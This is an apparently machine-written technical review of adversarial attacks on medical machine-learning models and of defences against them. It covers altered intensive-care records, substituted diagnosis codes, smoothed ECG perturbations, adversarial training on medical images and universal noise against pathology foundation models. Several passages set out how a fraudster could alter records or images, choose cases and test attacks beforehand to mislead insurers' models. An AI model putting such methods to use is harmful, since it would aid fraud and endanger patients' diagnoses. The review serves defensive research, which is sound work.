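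For the invented record, suppose each 0.1 step in potassium or creatinine counts as one point. Replacing the diabetes code with one for diabetes with kidney complications counts as four, and inventing a lactate result counts as eight. Removing diabetes altogether counts as twelve, because earlier visits and prescriptions would contradict the removal. With a limit of six points, the attacker can raise potassium to 5.5, or replace the code and raise creatinine to 1.3, but cannot remove the diagnosis. An attacker who changes creatinine must also change the estimated kidney filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine, age and sex.

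How hard each change is to make depends on who is attacking. A billing clerk can replace a code but may be unable to edit results that arrive directly from the laboratory's analyser. A doctor can repeat a blood test and submit whichever result is more useful. An intruder in the hospital's database could change both the code and the test result. The set of allowed changes is therefore part of the threat model, and nobody can derive it from the data alone.

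### Sparse changes to intensive-care measurements

Researchers have worked on separate parts of this definition. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) considered how many entries change. They argued that altering many fields at once makes little clinical sense because it can give the patient a disease he never had. For example, if a change adds both hypertension and heart failure, the record describes a different patient.

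The data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each of the 37,559 time series tracked 19 measurements over 48 hours: six vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 laboratory values. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step, predicted whether each patient would die in hospital. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but only 41% of the patients it predicted would die did so.

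The attack looks for an altered record *X̃* that solves

$$\min_{\tilde X}\; \max\big\{Z(\tilde X)_{y} - Z(\tilde X)_{\tilde y},\, -\kappa\big\} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |\tilde X_{ij} - X_{ij}|$$

*Z* is the model's score for each outcome before conversion to probabilities, *y* is the model's current prediction and *ỹ* is the outcome the attacker wants. The first term falls as the score for *ỹ* overtakes the score for *y*, and κ, usually zero, sets how far ahead it must get. The second term penalises each change in proportion to its size. At each step the algorithm resets the smallest changes to zero, leaving a few larger ones. A higher λ leaves fewer changes, but each has to be bigger.

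The attack reversed the prediction for more than half of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive. It did this by changing about 3% of the entries, none by more than 15% of the range between the lowest and highest values in the data. Turning a predicted death into a predicted survival was harder. Changes to entries from the last few hours usually had the most effect.

These changes are larger than they sound. A grid of 19 measurements over 48 hours has 912 entries, so 3% is about 27 altered values. If the potassium values in the data ran from 2.8 to 5.6 mmol/L, a change of 0.15 would be 0.42 mmol/L, or seven times the budget in the invented record. Before the attack, Sun and colleagues also filled in missing results with the patient's own average and replaced outliers, so some of the altered values may never have been measured.

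The attack had no consistency rules either. Three of the 19 measurements are the blood's acidity (pH), its bicarbonate and its carbon dioxide pressure (PaCO₂), and chemistry ties them together:

$$\mathrm{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{HCO_3^-}}{0.03 \times \mathrm{PaCO_2}}$$

With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and PaCO₂ at 40 mmHg, the pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises PaCO₂ to 50 mmHg and leaves bicarbonate alone, the pH should fall to 7.30. A record that still shows 7.40 is inconsistent, though a check for this would need some tolerance because the results may come from different samples. PaCO₂ and bicarbonate were among the three measurements that the attack exploited most when changing predictions from survival to death, so such a check might have blocked many of its changes.

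Sun and colleagues wanted to show clinicians which measurements could mislead the model if recorded wrongly, and which tests were worth repeating. The missing rules are less serious for this purpose than they would be in a study of fraud, because a mistyped or mislabelled result can easily contradict the rest of the record.

### Swapping one diagnosis for a related one

Codes need a different search because a code cannot change by a small amount. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) allowed only substitutions between codes in the same diagnostic category. The study used insurance claims to predict heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with 9,540 to 12,320 patients for each condition. Patients averaged about 40 visits and between four and five codes per visit.

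The attacker could change at most five codes, all within 20 visits, and considered up to ten substitutes for each. Even so, 20 visits hold about 85 codes, which gives some 33 million ways to choose five of them and about three trillion possible altered records. MedAttacker first measures how much removing each visit and each code changes the model's score. It then uses reinforcement learning, which learns from trial and reward, to decide which codes to attack, and picks the substitute that changes the score most. The attack needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need the model to report a numerical score and answer many queries.

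The share of test patients whose correct prediction the attack overturned varied widely between three published models:

| Model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| Retain | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| SAnD | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |

Random swaps under the same limits succeeded only about 1% of the time, so nearly all of the attack's success comes from the search. Ye and colleagues divided successes by the whole test set, including patients the model had already misclassified, which makes the models look somewhat safer than they were. They recommend the transformer design used in SAnD, although SAnD was easier to fool than Retain on kidney disease.

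These rates are low compared with the near-total failure of image models under attack, partly because of the limits on the attacker. Allowing 15 changes instead of five raised the attack's success rate against HiTANet on heart failure from 23.1% to 30.5%. Letting the attacker choose from 40 visits, still with five changes, raised it to 31.3%.

In one example, three code swaps permitted by a category rule cut a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. Low back pain became a neck complaint, chronic airway obstruction became a form of chronic bronchitis, and alcohol abuse became alcohol dependence in remission. Each new code is valid and related to the old one. But the patient's next two visits still record alcohol abuse, so the altered history contains a remission followed by a relapse. That is possible, though a rule that compares visits could flag it. The neck complaint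 is harder to justify, because the patient would know that the pain was never in the neck.

### An ontology and a learned measure of similarity

A shared category is a weak guarantee, since related codes can exclude each other. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, give the example of type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are neighbours in the classification but almost never occur in the same patient. Their attack adds, removes or replaces codes and uses a medical ontology, a tree that groups diagnoses or drugs by meaning. A new code must share a parent in that tree with an existing code and appear in more than 75% of the records that contain the existing code.

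A further limit applies to the whole record. A neural network turns the original and altered histories into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and the attack stops if their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, falls below 0.90.

The researchers targeted four survival models, which estimate the time until an event, in this case acute kidney injury. The data covered 77,809 hospital patients, and the researchers attacked the records of 3,549. They measured the concordance index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

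| Model | All patients: before | All patients: after | Known event times only: before | Known event times only: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

A value of 0.08 means that the attack put more than nine in ten pairs in the wrong order. However, the attacker knew the patients' outcomes, which nobody knows in advance. The method lowers the predicted time for patients with no recorded kidney injury, raises it for those who had one, and sorts the second group by when the injury happened. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be able to tell which patients are most urgent from early medical judgement, but that is much less than knowing the outcomes. When the test included only patients with known event times, the attack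 on CoxCC and DeepSurv did far less damage. For the other two models, the paper prints starting values that are identical to four decimal places for both groups of patients, which suggests a copying error.

The changes were also larger than the paper's word "subtle" implies. The code that the attack added most often, in 12.4% of cases, was for a heart attack. A real heart attack leaves records of blood tests, heart tracings and treatment. It also raises the risk of kidney injury, so a model that responds to the code is working properly. In the paper's case study, the attack removed two of the patient's 44 codes, replaced four and added five, and the similarity score was still 0.96. One replacement changed a barbiturate to a benzodiazepine. Both are sedatives, but the pharmacy would have a record of which one it supplied.

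The network that measured similarity was trained to predict survival, so it probably gives most weight to whatever helps with that prediction. Its similarity scores can't replace asking doctors or claims reviewers whether the altered history looks like the same patient.

### Validity rules for a questionnaire

Explicit rules are easier to inspect than a learned score. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, wrote 247 rules for attacks on a program that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. It was trained on 50 answers from each of 182,630 respondents to the US National Health Interview Survey. Some rules limit a single value, others preserve known correlations, and others are conditional, such as requiring a pregnant respondent to be female and between 15 and 50. After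 each attack, software adjusts the altered answers until they satisfy the rules.

Liu ran six white-box attacks on 1,000 people whom the model had classified correctly, using seven budgets between 0.1 and 2.0. The average success rate across budgets ranged from 33% for FGSM to 65% for a combination of several attacks. These averages are hard to interpret because the answers run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 2.0 allows any answer to be changed to any other. At the smallest budget, the success rates were 18% for FGSM and 37% for the combination. Even that budget allows an age to change by more than three years, and the paper describes a change from 45 to 55 as realistic ageing or measurement uncertainty.

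The paper reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible examples, but this means that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget passed an initial check of value ranges. The figure does not measure what share of the altered questionnaires a doctor would accept.

Some of the rules are medically wrong. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, which would reject many real patients with hypertension. Another allows chronic obstructive lung disease only with smoking or exposure at work, although people without either can develop it. Such rules make an attack look harder than it is, because they forbid records that real people have. The paper's list of questions includes neither blood pressure nor blood glucose, so several of its example rules could not have affected this model.

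A more basic rule comes from how software stores the answers. It splits the survey's question about general health into several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible reply, and only one can be "yes". An attack that adjusts each column separately can produce a record of a person in both excellent and poor health. Any test on tabular data should forbid such records before applying medical rules.

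A respondent can lie on a questionnaire, which leaves a reviewer with no original answer for comparison. The size of the change then matters only if another document contradicts the false answer.

### Heart tracings and the shape of a perturbation

An electrocardiogram (ECG), or heart tracing, is closer to an image. Its values are voltages measured many times a second, all in the same unit, so one limit for every value makes some sense. But neighbouring values depend on each other because the heart's signal follows a characteristic curve. PGD doesn't account for this, so its perturbation tends to jump between +ε and −ε.

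Han and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, found that the jumps leave small square steps that a heart could not produce, as *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* explains. They therefore built smoothing into the attack. In its simplest form, the attacker searches for a rough pattern θ but adds a smoothed version of it to the tracing:

$$\delta_t = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_{t-k}$$

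The weights *w* follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve and sum to one, so each point becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ roughly approximate this curve. They turn a jump from −10 to +10 into −10, −5, +5, +10, while a pattern that alternates between +10 and −10 at every point disappears. Because the attack searches for θ with the smoothing already in place, it finds slow changes that survive. Smoothing a PGD attack after it is finished could remove much of its effect. The smoothed attacks fooled a single network 74% of the time.

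The leads in the usual twelve-lead hospital tracing must also be consistent with each other. Each lead records the voltage from a different angle, and some leads are sums or differences of others. For instance, lead II equals lead I plus lead III at every moment. Neither a limit on each value nor smoothing enforces this relation.

### An ensemble that knows when it is unsure

The decorrelated-network study tested a defence against both PGD and the smoothed attack. The defence averages the answers of a group of networks, called an ensemble. Ordinary ensembles help little because adversarial examples transfer between networks that have learned the same patterns. To make the networks differ, the researchers penalised correlation between the networks' internal features during training and gave each network a different band of frequencies from the tracing. The penalty added about ten minutes to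 a training time of nearly six hours per network.

The ensemble measures its uncertainty by how much its members disagree:

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H\big(f_k(x)\big)$$

*H* is the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. Suppose one network gives a 95% probability of an abnormal rhythm and another gives 5%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.20, so *I*, the difference, is 0.49. If an attack makes both networks give the same wrong answer with 95% confidence, *I* is zero and the clinic gets no warning.

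The researchers used a single-lead data set with four classes and a twelve-lead one with nine. The data sets store voltages on different scales, so the attack budgets, 50 for the first and 0.05 for the second, can't be compared directly. Each cell below gives the accuracy, then the share of tracings on which the ensemble was either right and confident or wrong and unsure, averaged over all confidence thresholds. The attacked columns show results under the smoothed attack.

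| Ensemble | Single lead, unaltered | Single lead, attacked | Twelve leads, unaltered | Twelve leads, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% / 81.7% | 3.3% / 18.6% | 80.3% / 77.9% | 7.5% / 33.0% |
| Decorrelated, split by frequency | 85.6% / 81.1% | 3.9% / 66.4% | 80.3% / 71.5% | 5.6% / 66.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% / 78.0% | 59.2% / 61.0% | 58.4% / 51.4% | 21.8% / 60.0% |

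The decorrelated ensemble gave almost no correct diagnoses under attack, but it usually assigned low confidence to its wrong ones, so it could pass those tracings to a clinician. This is useful if a clinician has time to read them. Adversarial training preserved more correct diagnoses under attack, but on the twelve-lead data it lowered accuracy on unaltered tracings by 22 percentage points.

On unaltered twelve-lead tracings, the decorrelated ensemble was exactly as accurate as the ordinary one, but the second figure was lower, at 71.5% compared with 77.9%. The study's other measurements imply that roughly 20% of its correct classifications were uncertain, compared with 10% for the ordinary ensemble. A clinic would have to read the additional uncertain tracings every day, even if it was never attacked.

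The study also simulated a clinic in which half of all tracings were attacks, far more than any real clinic is likely to see. Its attacks targeted every network in the ensemble. An even harder test would use attacks designed to make the networks agree, since agreement hides an attack from this defence.

### Models that combine several kinds of image

Some models combine scans of different kinds, such as MRI and CT. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) presents one called MAIL and a hardened version, Robust-MAIL. Robust-MAIL replaces some of the network's learned filters with random ones and adds noise to the parts that weight features by importance, so that an attacker cannot predict exactly how the network will respond. It is also trained on attacked images. The paper reports that the two models outperformed existing methods on 20 public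 data sets, with gains of up to 9.34% and up to 78.3% less computation. These figures cover both models, so they do not measure robustness alone.

The attack tests used six of the data sets, including skin photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays. The results for rival defences suggest that some of the attacks were weak. On skin photographs, a defence that relies on random filters alone kept 59.5% accuracy under PGD and 68.9% under AutoAttack, and three other defences also scored eight to ten points higher under AutoAttack. AutoAttack normally combines four strong attacks and counts the model as wrong if any of them succeeds, so it should usually lower accuracy at least as much as PGD does. The paper lists AutoAttack as a black-box attack, although three of its four standard attacks use the model's gradients.

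Defences that rely on randomness are also easy to overrate. Dhar and colleagues describe a training procedure that computes an attack against one random set of filters, then runs the network with another. A determined attacker would instead average the gradient over many random sets, just as the designer of an adversarial patch averages over many positions.

Each of the six collections contains only one kind of image, so the tests also do not show what happens when someone alters a patient's CT scan but not the MRI. Comparing the two scans might expose the change, or the altered scan might be enough to mislead a model that uses both. This would matter even more for a model that combines a scan with a patient's record, because different people may control each.

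Using a single ε for all kinds of image raises the problem of units again. CT scanners measure density on a scale with about 4,000 levels. If a developer compresses the whole scale into an 8-bit image, one brightness step covers about 16 units of density. If the developer keeps only the 400-unit range that radiologists often use for soft tissue, one step covers about 1.6 units. The same budget of 1/255 therefore allows a physical change ten times larger in the first model than in the second.

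### What a defence inherits from the changes it was built for

A defence protects against the set of changes its developer chose, so its value depends on how well that set covers realistic attacks. For heart tracings, it covers smoothed attacks well. An average of values between −ε and +ε also lies between −ε and +ε, so PGD could have made every smoothed perturbation. A network that withstood every change within the limit would therefore withstand the smooth ones too. In the single-lead tests, the adversarially trained ensemble was 53.3% accurate under PGD and 59.2% under the smoothed attack. However, the developer may have given up some accuracy to resist square steps that no attacker would use to deceive a cardiologist.

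Other plausible changes to a tracing far exceed the limit. If someone swaps the electrodes on the patient's arms, lead I turns upside down and a peak of 1 millivolt becomes a trough of the same depth. Staff do this by accident, so a person who did it on purpose could claim it was a mistake.

The overlap between numerically small changes and realistic ones is much worse in patient records. A proof that a model's answer never changes when each field moves by 0.1 standard deviations would cover impossible records, such as one with an age of 68.6, a date of birth that makes the patient 67, and a value of 0.96 in a yes-or-no field for diabetes. It would not cover replacing one valid code with another, although three such replacements were enough to change HiTANet's prediction. A robust accuracy of 90% for such a model means little unless the developer also publishes which fields were fixed, which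 substitutions were permitted, and what costs and rules applied.

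## What adversarial training gains and costs on clinical data

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It is the most widely studied way to make a model withstand small changes to its inputs. Most studies use images, where setting the same limit on how much each value can change makes more sense than it does in patient records.

In ordinary training, the developer looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces each example with its worst allowed version:

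$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The "max" is the attacker's usual search, here for a perturbation δ, and the "min" is the developer's search for weights that keep even the highest loss low. In practice the developer alternates between them:

1. Take a small batch of images, for example 64.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, often for ten steps.
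3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, then repeat with new images and new attacks.

Adversarial training needs new attacks each time the model's weights change, because attacks on the old weights may no longer work. Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) put the total at about ten times the computing needed for ordinary training.

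Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, explain what this does to the model. (They are a different team from the one that smoothed the ECG attacks.) For a small budget, and leaving out smaller terms, the worst loss is roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1$$

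The last term adds up the size of the gradient over all pixels. Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on steepness, and Ma and colleagues had found that the loss around medical images was very steep. The penalty also explains the drawback of adversarial training, because a model with a very flat response may miss small differences that separate one diagnosis from another.

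### Balancing unaltered and attacked images

The formula above trains the model only on attacked images. A common variant called TRADES, which Mouton and colleagues used, keeps a separate term for the unaltered ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(h_\theta(x),\, y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much an attack on the image changes the model's probabilities, and it is zero if they do not change. The developer chooses the weight β according to how much stability matters relative to accuracy.

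Suppose an image shows disease. Model A gives disease a probability of 90% on the unaltered image and 60% after an attack, while model B gives 70% both times. Model A's ordinary loss is 0.11 and its KL term is 0.23. Model B's are 0.36 and zero. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.36, so training would favour A. With β = 5, the value Mouton and colleagues chose, A's total rises to 1.24 and training favours B, although B is less certain of the disease on the unaltered image. Both models still classify this image correctly, but for a patient with fainter signs, the same loss of certainty could lead to a missed diagnosis.

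### The cost on everyday photographs

Researchers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without saying how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 models in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The averages below come from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

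| Photographs and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, overall distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel's largest average losses, up to 29.5 points, come from comparing robust models with the best ordinary model on record. That comparison exaggerates the loss from adversarial training because the best ordinary models often have a better design or more training data. The matched comparison is fairer, although about half of the matches use a related design rather than the same one. On ImageNet, every match uses the same design, but the ordinary models were trained with an older recipe, so the true loss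 could be higher.

The most robust ImageNet model in the ranking does better than these averages. Its clean accuracy is 78.8%, but it classifies only 62.1% of photographs correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Average clean accuracy among robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The ranking includes no models newer than 2024, so it may understate what developers can do now.

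### Testing for nonrobust features in medical images

Part of the loss may be unavoidable if accurate models depend on nonrobust features, which a very small change can reverse. A disease might, for example, make certain pixels brighter and others darker by 2/255 on average. No single pixel is enough to identify the disease, but a model that combines thousands of them can recognise it reliably. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255 can reverse the pattern, making the diseased image look healthier, by this measure, than a healthy one. To withstand this attack, a model has to ignore the pattern.

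Mouton and colleagues looked for such patterns in five data sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The sets show colorectal tissue under the microscope (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal cross-sections (OctMNIST), organs on CT slices (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each set, they trained an ordinary model and took the training images it classified correctly. They chose a random target class for each image, used 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make the model predict that class, and relabelled the altered image to match.

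To a specialist, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. A slide of fat might be labelled "muscle" because the attack added whatever faint pattern the first model associates with muscle. The researchers then trained a second model on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. If nonrobust features were useless, the second model would do no better than chance.

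The second model did far better than chance. On PathMNIST, which has nine classes, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays it was 81.62%, compared with 50%. This is good evidence that medical images contain useful patterns that people do not see, although an attack of this size may also add faint traces of features a specialist could recognise. The patterns were also fragile to other changes. When the researchers blurred the test images or changed their contrast, the model usually did only slightly better than chance.

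### Results on five medical data sets

Mouton and colleagues next used TRADES to train models that rely mainly on robust features. They attacked each training image with ten steps of PGD at 4/255, then tested the trained models with AutoAttack at the same budget.

| Data set | Clean balanced accuracy after adversarial training | Balanced accuracy under attack | Drop caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
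| PathMNIST | 76.08% | 57.45% | 18.6 points |
| OctMNIST | 72.60% | 59.00% | 13.6 points |
| BreastMNIST | 74.75% | 64.79% | 10.0 points |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.68% | 73.85% | 9.8 points |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.71% | 67.88% | 5.8 points |

The ordinary models got almost every attacked image wrong, so adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by between 57 and 74 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by about 12 points on PathMNIST, where the ordinary model scored 88.55%, and by about 10 points on OctMNIST, where it scored 82.90%. The smallest loss across the five datasets was about 2 points.

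The robust models also handled most image corruption better on MedMNIST-C, a version of the test sets with added noise, blur, altered contrast and heavy compression. On PathMNIST, average accuracy rose from 24.89% for the ordinary model to 45.78% for the robust one, and on OctMNIST from 27.72% to 60.90%. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where adversarial training did not give the best result.

Adversarial training reduced the damage from corruption on PathMNIST, but a model that is right 46% of the time is still useless in a clinic. The comparison also favours adversarial training, because the ordinary models had not been trained on blurred or noisy images. Training them on such images would take less computation than adversarial training and might close much of the gap. All the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, which is too small to keep the fine detail that a clinical model might use in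 a chest X-ray. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for larger images and newer network designs but did not test them.

### How many attacks would justify the loss

These figures make it possible to replace the assumptions in Raff and colleagues' calculation with measurements. If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks and every error is equally harmful, the two PathMNIST models are equally good when

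$$(1-p)\times 88.55 = (1-p)\times 76.08 + p \times 57.45$$

The left side has no term for attacked images because the ordinary model gets almost none of them right. The solution is *p* = 12.47 / (12.47 + 57.45), or 17.8%. Raff and colleagues assumed that a robust model is as accurate on attacked images as on others, which would lower the threshold to 14.1%. Either way, roughly one image in six would have to be an attack before adversarial training raised overall accuracy. On a data set where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 2 points, the threshold would be about 3%.

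Image corruption lowers the attack rate at which the robust model becomes the better choice. If 20% of the unattacked images were as degraded as those in MedMNIST-C, the robust model's disadvantage on unattacked images would shrink from 12.5 points to 5.8, and the threshold would fall from 17.8% to 9.2%. If more than 37% were that degraded, the robust model would be better even with no attacks, although a hospital with so many poor images would do better to repair its equipment.

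Errors are rarely equally harmful, and the threshold is very sensitive to the difference:

| Harm of an error caused by an attacker, compared with an ordinary error | Share of inputs that must be attacks |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as great | 52% |
| Equal | 18% |
| 10 times as great | 2.1% |
| 100 times as great | 0.2% |

The first row could describe software used both in paying for minor procedures and in finding cancer. Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect the difference in harm, because it counts mistaking a tumour for normal tissue the same as mistaking fat for muscle. If a model only decides whether disease is present, the developer can lower the probability threshold for an alarm so that the model finds as many cases as before. The lost accuracy then appears as false alarms, which are usually less harmful than missed cases but take up clinicians' time.

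### Attackers who pick their cases

Using a single figure for *p* also assumes that attacks are spread evenly. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 10,000 images are attacks, and 80 of those are among 400 expensive, borderline claims. The attack rate is 20% in that group and 0.2% elsewhere. The insurer could use the robust model for the 400 claims and the ordinary one for the rest, so the loss of accuracy would not affect most patients. Attackers might respond by moving to cheaper claims, but that would limit what they could gain.

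But choosing cases helps the attacker too. The attacked accuracy of 57.45% on PathMNIST is an average over all images, and a fraudster can choose which images to submit. If he can try his attacks on a copy of the model first, he can discard the ones that fail. The attack works on about 43% of images, so someone with three patients has about an 81% chance of finding at least one image that works, and with ten patients success is almost certain. More than half of those 43% need no alteration, because the robust model already misclassifies 24% of unaltered images.

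This overstates the danger somewhat. AutoAttack counted any wrong answer as a success, while a fraudster usually needs a particular wrong answer. The fraudster may also have access only to a surrogate model, which predicts the real model's output less reliably. But robust accuracy is still a poor guide to the share of frauds a model would stop when the attacker can choose the patient and test attacks beforehand.

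### Pathology slides and vision transformers

An earlier study of cancer slides, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022), found a much smaller loss in performance. The researchers trained models to tell apart three kinds of kidney cancer and, separately, two kinds of stomach cancer, using slides from 897 and 191 patients in a public archive. They then tested the models on patients from hospitals in Aachen and Bern, 249 in each. Each slide is too large to process whole, so they cut it into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, ran the model on 100 of them and averaged the predictions.

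They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, before and after adversarial training. The figures are AUROCs under PGD attacks of three strengths.

| Task and model | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
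| Kidney, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

On kidney slides, adversarial training lowered the ResNet's AUROC by only 0.006 and prevented most of the damage from attacks. The transformer resisted attacks quite well without any special training, so Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended transformers for pathology products. Their description of transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust" is too strong. At the highest of the three attack strengths, PGD changed the ResNet's answer on 50% of kidney tiles and the transformer's on 14%, a ratio of about three and a half. The adversarially trained ResNet also did better on kidney slides than either version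 of the transformer.

The tiny attack budgets are probably a large part of why adversarial training did so little harm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the strongest attack in the table changes a pixel by about 0.4 brightness steps, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit file to store and about a tenth of what Mouton and colleagues allowed. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues raised the budget to 0.1, PGD succeeded on 64% of tiles for the ordinary ResNet and 61% for the ordinary transformer. A doctor began to notice the noise at about 0.13 to 0.19. That test used only one observer and three tiles, but it suggests that an attacker could go well beyond the budgets at which the transformer looked safe and still go unnoticed.

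The study also tested AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image, whereas PGD adds noise. Training on PGD did not help the ResNet resist AdvDrop. At the lowest setting, AdvDrop succeeded on 69% of tiles before and after training. At the highest setting, its success rate rose from 56% before training to 76% after.

Pathology has since moved to transformers, though mainly for other reasons. Developers now train large "foundation models" on huge numbers of slides and adapt them to many tasks. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one such model, UNI2-h, to compute a fixed noise pattern, which they added to tissue images of nine classes. UNI2-h's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, about what guessing would give. The same pattern cut the accuracy of Virchow2, which the researchers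 had not used to make it, from 97.2% to 25.5%, and that of Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%.

The budget was 20, apparently in brightness steps, which is about 50 times that of the strongest attack in the table above. The 2022 and 2026 results are therefore compatible. Transformers tolerate very small changes better than older networks, but they fail under larger ones that a busy pathologist could still miss. The damage was smaller in a test on SlideChat, a program that answers questions about whole slides. For this test the researchers computed a separate pattern against CONCH, the model that processes the image tiles for SlideChat. This pattern lowered SlideChat's overall accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%.

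### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Han and colleagues had reported in 2021 that adversarial training need not cost any accuracy. They changed a standard part of the network called batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside it:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a signal over the current batch, while γ and *b* are learned during training. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) proposed normalising clean and attacked images separately, because one set of statistics may fit neither. This method, called dual batch normalisation, passes both kinds of image through the same network but uses different values of μ, σ, γ and *b* for each.

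Han and colleagues tested adversarial training on 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans, 6,691 patches from lung CT scans and 191,027 chest X-rays. With a single set of normalisation values, it significantly lowered the AUROC on the knee and lung images and had less effect on the X-rays. With two sets, they found no significant difference between adversarial and ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

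That finding is weaker than it sounds because the X-ray test set contained only 202 scans, which gives an accuracy of 80% a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The researchers also counted a difference as significant only if *P* was below 0.001, so the test could easily have missed a real loss. A test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution is more convincing. In that test, the model with dual normalisation came close to the ordinary one but was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

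A more serious difficulty is that the user has to choose which normalisation to apply before knowing whether anyone has tampered with the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured both choices on CIFAR-10 photographs at a budget of 8/255. With the values for clean images, the network was 94.91% accurate on unaltered photographs and 0.10% accurate under AutoAttack. With the values for attacked images, it was 82.77% and 46.19% accurate, respectively. The network therefore contains an accurate model and a robust one, but the user can apply only one at a time. Han and colleagues also attribute their method's preserved accuracy to one set of values and its robustness to the other. Choosing correctly for each image would require a reliable detector of attacks.

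Zhang and colleagues also found that the separate learned values, γ and *b*, matter more than the separate statistics. Clean and attacked images were fairly similar inside the network, about as similar as clean and randomly noisy ones. The network needs two sets of values mainly because accuracy and robustness are different tasks. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since dual normalisation made their pathology models no more robust than plain adversarial training.

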